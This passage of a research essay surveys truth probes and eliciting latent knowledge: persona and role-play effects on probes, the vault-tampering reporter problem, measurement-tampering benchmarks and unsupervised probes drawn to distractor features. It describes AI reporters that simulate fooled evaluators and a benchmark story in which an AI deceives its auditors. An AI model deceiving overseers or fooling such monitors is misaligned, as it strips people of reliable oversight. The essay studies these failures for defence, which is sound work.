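and the lift is the change in $z$. The protection gap uses raw scores. Write $\Delta_{EB}$ for the average change in the score of era-believed statements and $\Delta_{EF}$ for that of era-false ones. The gap is

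$$\Delta_{EB}-\Delta_{EF}.$$

The gap between the changes in era-believed and era-false scores can be large even when the era-believed scores have not moved, provided the era-false ones have fallen. Persona fine-tuning came close to this at layer 30, where Sturgeon and colleagues break down the changes by category. It lowered the era-false score by 1.67 and the era-believed score by only 0.07, a gap of 1.60, yet the probe scored Darwin's mistaken beliefs no higher than before. The system prompt lowered the era-false score by 1.88 and the era-believed score by 0.91, and it also lowered the scores of true statements. After persona fine-tuning, era-believed statements averaged 0.43 on the 0-to-1 scale, against 0.86 for true statements that the persona would have accepted.

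The choice of scale changes which training method has the larger gap. With a retrained probe and the 0-to-1 scale at layer 56, the gap was +0.20 for Open Character Training and within 0.04 of zero for persona fine-tuning. In raw scores at the same layer, the gap was larger for persona fine-tuning, at 0.93 compared with 0.56 for Open Character Training. I would therefore rely on the lift to judge whether a character's false beliefs have come to look true. The gap better supports the weaker claim that the probe's scores depend on the character.

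The paper describes the table's +0.12 for Open Character Training as a lift in one place and as a gap between era-believed and era-false statements in another. The +0.28 for emergent misalignment comes from statements that deny atrocities or praise those responsible for them, while the +0.05 comes from the historical personas' beliefs, so the two differ in subject matter as well as in training. The misaligned model's lift on ordinary facts was only +0.01.

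The amount of training isn't the only reason that results for a character differ from those for emergent misalignment. With 7,049 training examples of either kind, Llama showed a lift of +0.17 for a character and +0.44 for emergent misalignment. With 4,000 examples, the lifts were −0.03 and +0.18. The comparison was less consistent on the smaller Qwen 3 8B, where the character was slightly ahead at 4,000 examples and far behind at 7,049.

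The behavioural test results are mostly consistent with the lift. Models with persona fine-tuning defended era-believed claims 14% of the time, compared with 65% for claims that were both true and accepted in the persona's era, and 0.5% for era-false claims. They often stayed in character while withdrawing the claim. Higher probe scores also weakly predicted that a model would defend a statement when challenged (correlation 0.21). The misaligned models' high rates are weaker evidence, because those models defended false claims in every category, including plain geography, and may just have become less likely to withdraw any claim.

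### Truths that Darwin would have rejected

A comparison between era-believed and era-false statements covers only false statements, the bottom row of the four-cell table. A probe for "true and accepted by the persona" would classify both as negative, just as a truth probe would. To tell the two probes apart, a researcher needs true statements that the persona would have rejected, such as the germ theory of disease for someone who lived before the 1850s.

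Sturgeon and colleagues generated 120 truths that each persona would not accept. If the probe were detecting "true and accepted," role-play should have lowered the scores of these statements relative to truths that the persona accepted. None of the three lighter methods had a statistically significant effect of this kind. On Llama, Open Character Training lowered the scores by 0.15 on the 0-to-1 scale relative to accepted truths, and it also made the model deny modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often. The drop in score appeared with a probe retrained on the new model but not with the original probe, so the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the change in behaviour.

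The lack of an effect from the lighter methods is weaker evidence than it appears. The researchers did not match these statements by topic, because suitable pairs were hard to find. They also measured the effect at layer 30 of Llama, using a probe trained on plain text and applied to text in a chat format. Their check found that this transfer works at layer 56 but falls to chance at layers 24 to 30. A probe that can't tell true from false in chat format can't show that rejected truths still look true. The result for persona fine-tuning is better evidence, because it was measured at layer 56 with a retrained probe, and it also showed almost no effect on these statements.

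The researchers also checked whether the truth probe was just detecting what the persona would endorse. They trained a second probe to separate era-believed from era-false statements, and it was 95.2% accurate. Its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth probe's, with a cosine of −0.003 between them.

This shows that the two probes use different directions, but not that their scores vary independently. The covariance between the scores of probes $w_1$ and $w_2$ is

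$$w_1^{\top}\Sigma\,w_2,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers that are always equal. A probe that reads only the first number is at right angles to one that reads only the second, yet they always give the same score. Random directions in a large model are nearly at right angles anyway. The geometry is therefore no substitute for disagreement cases.

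A more useful check was to remove the endorsement direction from the activations and measure the gap again. After Open Character Training, 61% of the gap remained on Llama and 78% on Qwen. Most of the gap must therefore come from some other direction, which might represent truth or another property that differs between the two sets of statements.

### Likely in context, or true

One such property is how likely a statement is to appear in the text. A claim about the aether is more likely to follow a page of Victorian biography than a page about computers, so a probe that tracked likelihood would produce a protection gap even if what the model represents as true did not change.

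General plausibility does not explain the gap, because era-believed and era-false statements scored nearly the same before the role-play (−1.10 and −0.97). Likelihood in a particular context is harder to rule out as an explanation. As a control, Sturgeon and colleagues replaced the persona's biographical facts with facts about other historical personas or with encyclopedia facts of similar length. The gaps on Llama were as follows.

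| Facts in the context | Protection gap |
|---|---|
| About the right persona | +0.88 |
| About other personas | +0.67 |
| From Wikipedia | +0.36 |
| In the style of Wikipedia | +0.33 |

About three-quarters of the gap appeared even when the facts described other people. Beliefs shared by people of different eras may explain part of this, but the Wikipedia facts produced a gap too. On Qwen, only facts about the right persona produced a positive gap. The Llama figures are again from layer 30, so they may provide little evidence about truth in either direction.

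A researcher could test the likelihood explanation more directly by recording the probability the model assigns to each statement in the character's context. If era-believed statements still score higher than era-false ones with the same probability, likelihood can't explain the difference.

### Conversations that reverse the probe

The main evidence that role-play can change a truth probe's readings comes from *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026). The researchers trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate factual from non-factual answers to general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. When they told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it examples of reversed answers, the probe began to rate wrong answers as more factual than right ones.

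A probe trained only on ordinary questions might have learned which answer the model was supposed to give. The researchers therefore added opposite-day questions, labelled according to the facts, to the training data. The same remedy worked for Jayabahu's probes, and the new probe's outputs matched the facts on opposite-day questions.

They then replayed two conversations in which the model appears to claim that it is conscious or, after a discussion of chakras, that it is a god. The improved probe also reversed on questions related to the conversation. When a script had the model argue both sides of whether it was conscious, the probe's readings switched back and forth as the model changed roles. The model's own accuracy fell from 78% to zero on the questions about chakras, but only from 99% to 95% on general questions. Contrast-consistent search usually did worse than chance on the questions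 related to the conversation.

The probe's readings on general questions stayed roughly the same throughout, but this does not show that it tracked the truth on them. A character who claims to be a god presumably still believes that sound can't travel through a vacuum, so on those questions the character's belief matches the truth. All the results are compatible with a probe that detects what the current speaker sincerely believes. Opposite day separates the truth from the required answer but not from the speaker's belief, because someone playing the game still knows the real answers.

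Sturgeon and colleagues found that a system prompt moved the probe's scores much less than this. Several differences could explain the gap. Their prompts describe a character without stating its false beliefs, while the model asserts those beliefs in Lampinen and colleagues' conversations. Lampinen and colleagues also chose questions about consciousness and chakras, on which the model was less reliable from the start, and whether a language model is conscious is disputed. They took their readings from the model's own "Yes" or "No," whereas Sturgeon and colleagues placed the statement in the user's message. This last difference is probably not the main reason, because the results for the historical personas changed little when the statement appeared in the model's message instead.

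Lampinen and colleagues saw little change in the probe when the model had apparently written a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the Sun, so false content alone is not enough to reverse it. They interpret the reversals as role-play rather than a change in the model's knowledge. The reversals were weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model and almost absent in the 4-billion-parameter one, so a result from a small model may not hold for a large one.

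Telling a model to lie is a poor substitute for adding a character with mistaken beliefs. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) told models to judge statements incorrectly and trained probes to predict the resulting answers. They take the probes' success as a sign that the factual signal survives the instruction. But if a model obeys an instruction to always give the wrong answer, its output is the opposite of the truth, so a probe that can predict one can also predict the other. To separate the truth from the model's output, the researcher needs either a single probe that works on both honest and dishonest answers, or a character who is wrong about some things and right about others.

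The layer matters in these comparisons too. In four models, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, compared the direction that separates true from false when background text is present with the direction when it is absent. The two directions were nearly at right angles in early layers and closest in the middle layers. In three of the models they moved apart again in later layers for some datasets, including one where the text contradicted what the model had learned. This fits the success of middle layers with Alice and Bob. But in the historical study, the probe failed at layers 24 to 30 of Llama 3.3 70B and worked at layer 56, so a researcher has to check several layers of each model.

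### When the model comes to share the character's belief

A disagreement case for latent knowledge requires the model to represent something different from what the character believes. Training can remove that difference by leading the model to represent the aether as real, as Darwin did. The aether statement then no longer distinguishes what the model represents from what Darwin believed.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, show how the same prompt can have either effect. They placed false facts in the system prompt of Qwen3-8B and used a "Jacobian lens," which translates a model's activations into the words they make more likely. In the original model, words like "false" and "wrong" became prominent in the activations when the text relied on the false fact. They then fine-tuned the model on documents about thousands of false facts, with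 the relevant fact in a special tag before each document. After this training, a new false fact in the tag produced no more of these words than a true one.

The lens was not trained on labelled true and false statements, so it is a useful check on the probes. It could still miss a representation of falsehood unconnected to those words. The change was also incomplete, since the model gave up the new facts under pressure more readily than models trained on documents about a single fact. According to Sutradhar and Roger's summary, *Believe It or Not* similarly found that prompts did not implant beliefs as deeply as training on documents.

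A prompted character is therefore the safer source of cases where belief and truth differ, but the conversations about chakras show that even this may be unsafe if the role-play goes on long enough. Before using a character, a researcher can ask the model the same questions outside the role, challenge its claims within the role, and check whether it reasons from those claims.

The opposite concern is that fine-tuned quirks may be easier to separate from truth than natural beliefs are. Mallen and colleagues note that fine-tuning probably overwrote some of the model's natural mechanisms, and that Bob's rules did not have to compete for space with large amounts of other knowledge. They consider it implausible that a model keeps a separate representation of every person's knowledge active in most contexts. They mostly used a light form of fine-tuning, but full fine-tuning gave a similar average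 recovery (53% instead of 56%), so the choice of method probably doesn't explain their findings. This similarity doesn't show that a model stores a belief learned from millions of documents in the same way as Bob's rule about first digits.

Darwin's beliefs come from such documents, but the labels for the statements about him come from the modern consensus. In all four cells, a statement is labeled "true" exactly when a well-informed person today would accept it. The three candidates, truth, Darwin's belief and that person's belief, can combine in eight ways, but the data contain only four of them. Adding Darwin reduces the number of rules that fit the data from 64 to 16, and one of the 16 is "what a well-informed person today believes."

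## Separating truth from human belief when people do not know the answer

Researchers can use Darwin's mistakes to separate truth from what Darwin believed because people today know better. To rule out "what a well-informed person today believes", they need statements that well-informed people get wrong, but labellers will get those wrong too. If labellers honestly record what they think, every label matches the labeller's belief, so items labelled by judgement can never include one where the label and the belief differ. Taking a majority vote among more labellers only replaces one person's belief with the majority's. Keeping only the items that labellers are sure about doesn't help either, because people can be sure and wrong.

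*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes when feedback on cases that people understand is enough to determine the rest. In its linear setting, the understood cases must have "enough variety in the vector space of feature strengths". For example, let $T$ be the true answer and $B$ the answer people believe, each $1$ for yes and $-1$ for no, and suppose a reporter answers $aT+bB$. On every case that people understand, $T=B$, so the answer is $(a+b)T$. The labels require only that $a+b=1$, which both an honest reporter ($a=1$, $b=0$) and an evaluation simulator ($a=0$, $b=1$) satisfy, however many such cases there are. A single correctly labeled case with $T=1$ and $B=-1$ adds the equation $a-b=1$, which leaves only the honest reporter.

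When people do not know the answer, the label has to come from something other than their judgement, such as a record, a measurement or a proof. The model also has to represent the answer, or there is nothing for a probe to find. If a model correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event but answers that the event did not happen, Christiano and colleagues suggest this is a sign that it represents its answer as wrong.

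Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, ran an experiment that met both conditions. Their method uses no outside labels. It searches for a set of labels with a high value of

$$\alpha\sum_i \log P(y_i\mid x_i,\ \text{all the other labelled examples})-\text{number of contradictions},$$

where $P$ is the probability that the model gives to label $y_i$ for example $x_i$, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. In one task, the model saw two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and had to pick the man's. The correct answers came from what the bloggers had reported about themselves. Human annotators were right 60% of the time, while the method reached 80%, the same as the model achieved with correct labels. If it had found "what a person would guess", it would have scored about 60%.

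Truth was easy to separate from human belief here, though, because the annotators' guesses were only a little better than chance. Separating them is much harder when people are right about almost everything and confident about their few mistakes.

### Looking for confidence where people have none

Burns has proposed a way to identify a model's own belief without labels. Suppose a search of the activations finds two features that are consistent under negation, one for what a person would say and one for what the model believes. The researcher tests both on questions that are too hard for people but not for the model. The human feature should stay near 50%, because a person would not know the answer, while the model feature should be close to 0% or 100%. The confidence loss in contrast-consistent search already measures this difference.

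The proposal depends on a model representing only a few truth-like features. Burns expects this because it would seldom be useful for a model to work out whether, say, Bill Gates would agree with a statement unless the prompt required it. One bit of information is enough to choose between two features, and three bits are enough for eight. Burns also guessed in 2022 that the models of the time might represent only something like "what a human would say". If so, the search would find no second feature to compare it with.

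The test selects the more confident feature, which may not be the more accurate one. Someone who thinks the Great Wall is visible from the Moon may be quite sure of it, and a person watching doctored footage of the vault may be just as sure of what it shows. On such questions, the human feature looks as confident as the model's belief. A feature for what a conspiracy theorist would say might pass the test more easily than truth, because conspiracy theorists are often certain about questions that experts consider open. Language models can also be confident about questions that have no answer.

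The test doesn't have to work on every question, however. A researcher could use questions on which people are unsure to identify the feature that represents the model's belief, then read that feature on questions where people are confidently wrong. This works only if the feature represents the same thing on both kinds of question. To check that, the researcher needs to know the answers to some questions on which people are confidently wrong.

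### Judges who see less than the researcher

Christiano and colleagues consider creating such cases by having a trusted person operate the vault and try to deceive people who watch the footage. The operator, who planned the tampering, then writes the labels, so they can be correct even when every observer is confident that the diamond is safe.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets with a similar structure, in which several measurements take the place of the human judge. The measurements always match the real outcome in the *trusted* examples, but in the *untrusted* examples they sometimes all indicate success when the real outcome was a failure. The researchers withhold the real outcomes from the methods they are testing, and use them to score the results and to train a separate model whose score serves as a ceiling.

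The simplest dataset turns the vault into short Python programs. A protector and a robber each take a few actions, then three measurements check the vault's shine, its hardness and whether its printed description includes the word "Diamond". For example, the protector might rig the shine and description checks, and the robber might then replace the diamond with an equally hard rock. There are 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones, of which 10% are fake successes and 40% are real successes. The score is how often a method ranks a random real success above a random fake one, so guessing gives 0.5.

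A probe trained on the trusted examples could learn either the truth or the measurements. One of the methods tries to prevent it from learning the measurements by deleting them from the activations. Let $d$ be the average activation for untrusted examples where every measurement reports success, minus the average for the other untrusted examples, and let $n=d/\lVert d\rVert$. The method replaces each activation $z$ with

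$$z-\langle z,n\rangle\,n,$$

and then trains a probe on the trusted examples. Real and fake successes have the same measurements, so whatever distinguishes them must be something else, and the hope is that the probe now has to use it. Another method looks for examples where the measurements contradict one another, which suggests a failed attempt at tampering, and trains a probe to recognise what such attempts look like from the inside.

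These methods beat the simple baselines on most of the datasets but did not reach the ceiling. For the diamond programs, Roger and colleagues give two conflicting accounts of how close the best methods came. In another dataset, an AI in a story must reach a profit target and sometimes deceives its auditors instead. The ceiling was nearly perfect, so a model could learn to make the distinction, but no method came close. Some probes trained on the trusted stories scored well below 0.5, meaning they usually ranked fake successes above real ones. In a dataset about whether programs are correct, even the ceiling was low, so the methods' poor results are weak evidence about whether they can separate truth from measurements.

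The models were small by today's standards (the one used for the diamond programs had 350 million parameters), so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The design is still useful because the ceiling shows whether there was anything for a failed method to find.

The test separates the truth only from the beliefs of a judge whom the researcher has chosen to limit, so a probe could pass by tracking what the researcher believes. The stories have this problem because Roger and colleagues asked GPT-4 both what the auditors would find and whether the AI had really made its profit. The "truth" in that dataset is therefore GPT-4's opinion, and a perfect score would show only that a method can recover it. The diamond programs avoid this problem because running the code shows whether the diamond is still there.

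### Training on evaluators of different quality

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* pairs each training example with a description of whoever is judging the answer, including that judge's faults. After training, the developer gives the model a description of a better judge than any in the training data. If the model has learned how answers depend on the judge's quality, it might give the answers that an ideal judge would reward.

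One of its two experiments used single-digit addition. A user proposes an answer, and Qwen2.5-7B has to say whether it is correct. The model gets a reward of 1 for rejecting a wrong answer and $s$ for accepting it, where $s$ varies from 0.5 to 1.5. The prompt gives the judge's "suggestibility" as a percentage, from 33% when $s$ is 0.5 to 100% when it is 1.5. Training never includes percentages below 33%, and the main test uses 0%. The other experiment trained Llama 3.1 8B on political answers written from four viewpoints, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and then asked for answers that would satisfy an "unbiased" judge.

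| Result | No labels | Shuffled labels | Correct labels | Before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the sums | 51.5% | 48.4% | 73.8% | 52.6% |
| Wrongly accepted sums, as a share of all sums | 47.9% | 47.6% | 21.6% | 47.4% |
| Even-handed political answers | 49.8% | 49.4% | 64.8% | 82.0% |

About half of the proposed sums were wrong, and without correct labels the model accepted nearly all of the wrong ones. Correct labels helped a great deal on average, but not reliably. In six of nine training runs the model learned to follow the label, and in the other three it remained about as agreeable as the original model. In the political experiment, correct labels restored a little under half of the even-handedness that training on biased answers had removed.

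Neither experiment shows that the trend continues beyond the best evaluator used in training. In the addition task, rejecting a wrong sum earns 1 and accepting it earns $s$, so honesty already earns the higher reward whenever $s$ is below 1. This covers every label from 33% to just under 67%, which is half of the training range. At 0%, the model only had to keep doing what the better judges in training had rewarded. Without the labels, accepting and rejecting a wrong sum both earned 1 on average, which helps explain why that version did not become more honest. In the political experiment, an unbiased judge lies between the progressive and conservative ones. The model could also presumably do single-digit addition as well as any judge, so it had no knowledge that people lacked.

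Suppose judge $n$ notices tampering whose subtlety is at most $n$, and the training data come from judges 1 to 10. One reporter describes tampering of subtlety $k$ whenever $k\le n$. Another does so only when $k$ is also at most 12. Their answers are identical throughout training, but if a developer asks how judge 100 would assess tampering of subtlety 20, only the first reporter mentions it.

The Alignment Research Center raised this objection in 2022, after inviting proposals for solving the diamond problem. Several entrants had suggested training on a series of increasingly careful evaluators, $H(1)$ to $H(N)$, hoping the reporter would generalise to the truth. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* says that the reporter might instead learn to simulate some better evaluator $H(M)$, with $M$ greater than $N$, who can still be fooled. Labelling each example with its evaluator's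 number makes it harder for the reporter to succeed by simulating a single $H(M)$, because it must also reproduce the weaker evaluators' mistakes. But the reporter may then learn how the data were produced, and behave badly when it sees a number that no real evaluator could have had.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* acknowledges a similar risk, that a model might use the label to infer which real judge probably produced it, and so discount a description of a judge who could not exist. The paper argues that the model has reason to take even hypothetical descriptions seriously, because they provide information about the judge that the model would otherwise be unsure of, but leaves the question open.

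### Questions that people settle later

A researcher can wait until a question is settled instead of inventing a better judge. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, whose position astronomers worked out from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. A probe on a model with the same knowledge could have identified that position before anyone could check it. To separate truth from expert belief, the researcher needs questions that were settled later and on which most experts had expected the wrong answer.

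Two such questions came from mathematics in 2026. Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 that among $n$ points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than $n$. An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May, as The Decoder (2026) reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*. The second question was the exponent of matrix multiplication, which describes how quickly the work of multiplying two large square tables of numbers grows with their size. Many researchers expected it to be 2, and the best methods had reached about 2.37. Andreas Maier (2026) describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* how OpenAI published a faster method in October and then a proof in November that the exponent is exactly 9/4, or 2.25.

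This exponent makes a good test because statements that differ only in a number can separate three features.

| "The exponent is below ..." | True | Many experts expected it | Proved before October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | no | yes | no |
| 2.3 | yes | yes | no |
| 2.5 | yes | yes | yes |

The output of a probe for truth would change between 2.1 and 2.3. A probe that tracked experts' expectations would classify all three statements as true, and one that tracked published results would classify only the last as true. The statement "The exponent is above 2.1" is the other kind of disagreement case, a truth that many experts would have rejected.

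The model has to predate the answer, or it could have read it. It also has to represent the answer already, which is less likely if the answer was not yet known. If a probe on a model from early 2026 accepts "below 2.1", it may be tracking expert opinion, or it may be correctly detecting that the model shared the experts' mistake, so a failure on such a question shows little. A model that finds the proof does represent the answer by the end of its work, but by then its own text contains the argument, so a probe for what a reader of that text would conclude would also give the right answer. The researcher would have to look at the activations before the argument appears, and outsiders cannot do that with an unreleased model.

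GPT-6 Astra correctly answered some physics problems that the contributing experts had at first got wrong, and these are also promising cases. But the model stated those answers, so a probe could succeed by tracking what the model was going to say. A researcher could separate the truth from what the model was going to say by asking it to answer as one of the mistaken experts.

A researcher needs many unrelated questions on which experts were wrong. Statements derived from a single surprising theorem aren't enough, because a probe that happens to be right about the exponent will be right about all of them. On 20 unrelated questions, a probe that matched expert opinion would get none right, and random guessing would get about 10. Guessing would get 15 or more only about 2% of the time, so a score that high would be hard to explain by luck. The researcher also needs questions on which the experts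 turned out to be right. Otherwise a probe for "the opposite of what experts expect" would get a perfect score.

### Models that have read only old text

Researchers can find many more such questions with models trained only on text from before a certain date. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes one with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents similar models for Polish and lists others, including Ranke-4B, which has versions trained on text up to various years from 1913 to 1946, and ChronoGPT, which has a version for each year from 1999 to 2024.

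No published study appears to have used truth probes on these models to look for truths that the experts of the time rejected. Sturgeon and colleagues came closest with their work on historical characters, but their models had been trained on modern text and could have learned the modern answers from it.

The choice of questions would matter a great deal. From the 1920s until 1956, biologists believed that human cells have 48 chromosomes, when the number is 46. A model trained only on text from up to 1930 probably couldn't work out the correct number, so a probe that classifies 48 as true may be reading the model's belief correctly. Continental drift would be a better question. Most geologists rejected it in 1930, but some of the evidence for it, such as matching fossils on opposite sides of the Atlantic, was already in print. A capable enough model might have inferred from that evidence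 that the continents had moved.

Current models of this kind may not be capable enough. When Levine and colleagues showed theirs examples of Python code, it could write only one-line programs and small variations on the examples. On *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, the chat version of talkie scored 22.6 on knowledge questions, compared with 98.2 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Talkie scored 87.7 on writing in a style that fitted the date. Such models may therefore be better at showing what people of the time would have said than at representing truths those people missed.

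*GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* was trained on text written before 1900, then rewarded for explaining why the physics of that time could not account for observations such as radioactive decay. This may improve its reasoning, but it makes the model less suitable for a probe, because the prompt contains the contradictory evidence and training has rewarded the model for concluding that the accepted theory fails.

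Leaks are a more serious danger because they can be mistaken for success. A modern footnote about continental drift in a scanned book could make it seem that the model had derived the theory by itself. Levine and colleagues filtered their text for anachronisms, but the finished model still had information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for leaks by testing its models on dated events from a collection of 2,344. A correct answer about an event after the cutoff suggests that later text got into the training data. Each scientific question would need a similar check, since a model can fail questions about later wars even if its training data included a later paper on the scientific question.

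A series of models with successive cutoffs would offer a better comparison. *SciTBERT* (2026) provides such a series for scientific and technical text, with a separate model for each year from 2013 to 2025. In 2015, a clinical trial found that giving peanuts to babies early made peanut allergy much less likely, although doctors had long advised waiting. If a probe's output on this question changed only in the models from 2015 onwards, the probe would probably be following the published literature. A change in an earlier model would be more interesting but not conclusive. Earlier studies had pointed in the same direction and some experts had already changed their minds, so the probe might be tracking what those experts thought.

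### A simulator that knows more than the labellers

Christiano and colleagues raise a difficulty that applies to all of these sources of better labels. In their scheme with a human operator, suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could discover. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds that nobody has used them, and concludes that the diamond is safe. The operator labels the diamond unsafe, so training penalises a reporter that simulates the observer.

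A reporter escapes the penalty if it simulates a more thorough person, who checks all 100 weaknesses. That reporter gives the operator's answer every time. It fails only when an attack depends on something no person understands, such as a quirk of transistors that corrupts the computer's memory under conditions that look harmless. The predictor may represent this attack to forecast the footage, but the reporter will still answer that the diamond is safe.

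The next step would be to teach people more, perhaps with AI assistants that speed up scientific research. The labels would then cover subtler attacks, and the reporter could simulate the better-educated evaluators. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest, but they worry that acquiring some kinds of knowledge by training a predictor may take far fewer resources than doing the science needed to explain that knowledge to people. The predictor's knowledge could then continue to exceed that of any evaluator the developers have the resources to create.

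Questions settled later have the same limitation. The researcher labels the matrix statements using a proof that experts now accept, so "what experts will accept once they have seen a proof" fits the labels as well as truth does. More generally, for any method of obtaining correct labels, there is a possible evaluator who has access to that method, and a reporter can simulate that evaluator. Friedl and colleagues' theorem about perfect feedback allows for this outcome. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* notes that the ambiguity would disappear if people could read the model's own concepts through a correct translation, but the honest reporter is meant to supply that translation.

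Better labels are still useful despite this argument. A reporter that simulates someone who checks every known weakness is much safer than one that simulates a casual observer, and it may be safe enough for many purposes. Christiano and colleagues deliberately reject a strategy if they can describe any plausible case in which it fails, without estimating how likely that case is. A better-informed simulator may also have to do much more work, because it has to reproduce the reasoning of a more expert evaluator. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that the strongest version might be too slow or too complex for training to produce, or might answer every question correctly.

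## Choosing between the features that still fit

Better labels reduce the number of features that fit the data, but they seldom leave only one. When several features satisfy a search's stated criterion equally well, something outside the criterion determines which one the search returns. For a probe, this is often *salience*, or how strongly a feature stands out in the model's activations, and a salient feature may be unrelated to truth.

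### Every yes/no feature can pass

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that contrast-consistent search is an extreme case of this problem. Their first theorem is that, for any rule $h$ that gives each question the value 0 or 1, some probe has the lowest possible loss and answers every question exactly as $h$ does.

To prove it, let the probe give the "Yes" text the probability $p^+=h(q)$ and the "No" text the probability $p^-=1-h(q)$. The consistency loss and the confidence loss are then

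$$\big[h-(1-(1-h))\big]^2=0,\qquad \min\{h,\,1-h\}^2=0.$$

The second term is zero because one of $h$ and $1-h$ is always 0. Neither term can be negative, so no probe can do better. The probe's final answer is the average of $p^+$ and $1-p^-$, which is $h(q)$.

Suppose $h$ is 1 whenever a question has an even number of letters. "Are cats mammals?" has 14 and "Are bats birds?" has 12, so the probe answers yes to both with complete confidence. It is wrong about bats, but its loss is still zero. There are $2^N$ ways to answer $N$ questions yes or no, so with 20 questions, more than a million rules tie at zero loss.

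A second theorem covers imperfect probes. Any probe can be changed to match any rule's answers without changing its loss. Wherever the probe's verdict differs from the rule's, the change replaces both of the probe's probabilities with one minus their value, so that 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. Keeping the loss the same requires a confidence term that rewards probabilities near 1 as well as near 0, a correction that Farquhar and colleagues made to the original formula.

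These theorems describe which rules the loss favours and don't address which rules a probe can learn. A linear probe can compute only the rules that are easy to read from a model's activations, and counting letters is probably not one of them. But even among the rules that the probe can compute, the loss doesn't favour truth.

The consistency requirement also seems to contribute little in practice. Farquhar and colleagues compared contrast-consistent search with principal component analysis, a simpler method that ignores consistency and finds the direction along which the differences between paired texts vary most. The two methods agreed more often than independent methods of the same accuracy would. Farquhar and colleagues also cite an analysis of Burns and colleagues' original results, which found principal component analysis 97 to 98% as effective as contrast-consistent search.

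### Random words and Alice's opinions

Farquhar and colleagues then showed that unsupervised methods select features other than truth. They tested T5-11B, Chinchilla (70 billion parameters), and a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, all of which are now several generations old. They ran each method with 50 random seeds.

In the first experiment, each prompt contained a film review and a claim that the review was positive or negative. The researchers ended each prompt with "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. On Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones. Principal component analysis and a clustering method separated the prompts by the random word instead. With contrast-consistent search, the 50 probes differed only in their starting values, yet a substantial number identified the random word with 100% accuracy and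 others did not.

Both texts in a contrast pair end with the same random word, so the word by itself can't give them opposite scores. The methods must have found a less direct effect, such as a change in how the model represents "positive" and "negative" when "Banana" comes next.

The second experiment replaced the random word with an opinion. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and included at random either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative". The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment, and this time contrast-consistent search did so consistently. The effect was weaker in the T5 model trained to follow instructions, and became clear only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion several times. However, the probes may not have found a representation of Alice's opinion, because a feature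 for whether the word in her opinion matched the word in the final claim would give the same results, as Farquhar and colleagues point out.

In the third experiment, the task was to choose the topic of a short text. The prompt never stated Alice's opinion about the text being classified, but its examples showed her answering correctly except when the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the contrast-consistent probes on Chinchilla predicted Alice's wrong answer, though these probes still did well on other topics.

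This last result is the weakest of the three. The other unsupervised methods stayed accurate, and the T5 model trained to follow instructions showed no such effect. The texts also ended with a claim about what "Alice says", and whether that claim is true depends on what she says, not on the topic. A probe that predicted her wrong answer may therefore have judged the sentence correctly.

A probe trained with correct labels worked well throughout, so the activations still contained the right answers. The unsupervised methods missed them because something else stood out more.

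### The same failure in newer models

Canavan and colleagues tested more methods on Llama 3.1, with distractions closer to those in real data. They tried contrast-consistent search, principal component analysis, and a prompting method in which the model repeatedly relabels its own examples. For easy-to-hard generalisation, they trained a probe on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger.

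In one task, each grade-school maths problem came with a correct and an incorrect solution, and the method had to pick the correct one. The researchers added a cue to one solution at random, so the cue did not indicate which was correct. When the cue was a statement that a professor had reached the same answer, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation changed most methods' accuracy by no more than 5 points, and rewriting the solution in the past or future tense changed it by no more than 2.

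Another task used political statements with separate, uncorrelated labels for factual correctness and political leaning. With a prompt about whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers correctly followed political leaning. With a prompt about whether it was factually correct, nearly all the methods' answers still followed political leaning more closely than the facts. This was true even of the probe trained on number comparisons, whose labels had nothing to do with politics. This is stronger evidence than the banana experiment because political leaning was already part of the statements, not inserted into them.

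The researchers also mixed maths solutions with political value judgements, which have no objectively correct answer. A good method should give extreme scores to the maths and middling scores to the politics. They measured this with

$$\frac{\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(G)+\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(P)+\tfrac14(\mu_G-\mu_P)^2},$$

where $G$ stands for the scores on maths, $P$ for the scores on politics, and $\mu_G$ and $\mu_P$ for their averages. If the maths scores are evenly split between +1 and −1 and the political scores are all 0, the result is 100%. If the political scores are also evenly split between +1 and −1, it is 50%. No unsupervised or easy-to-hard method reached 60%, although some ranked correct maths solutions above incorrect ones more than 80% of the time.

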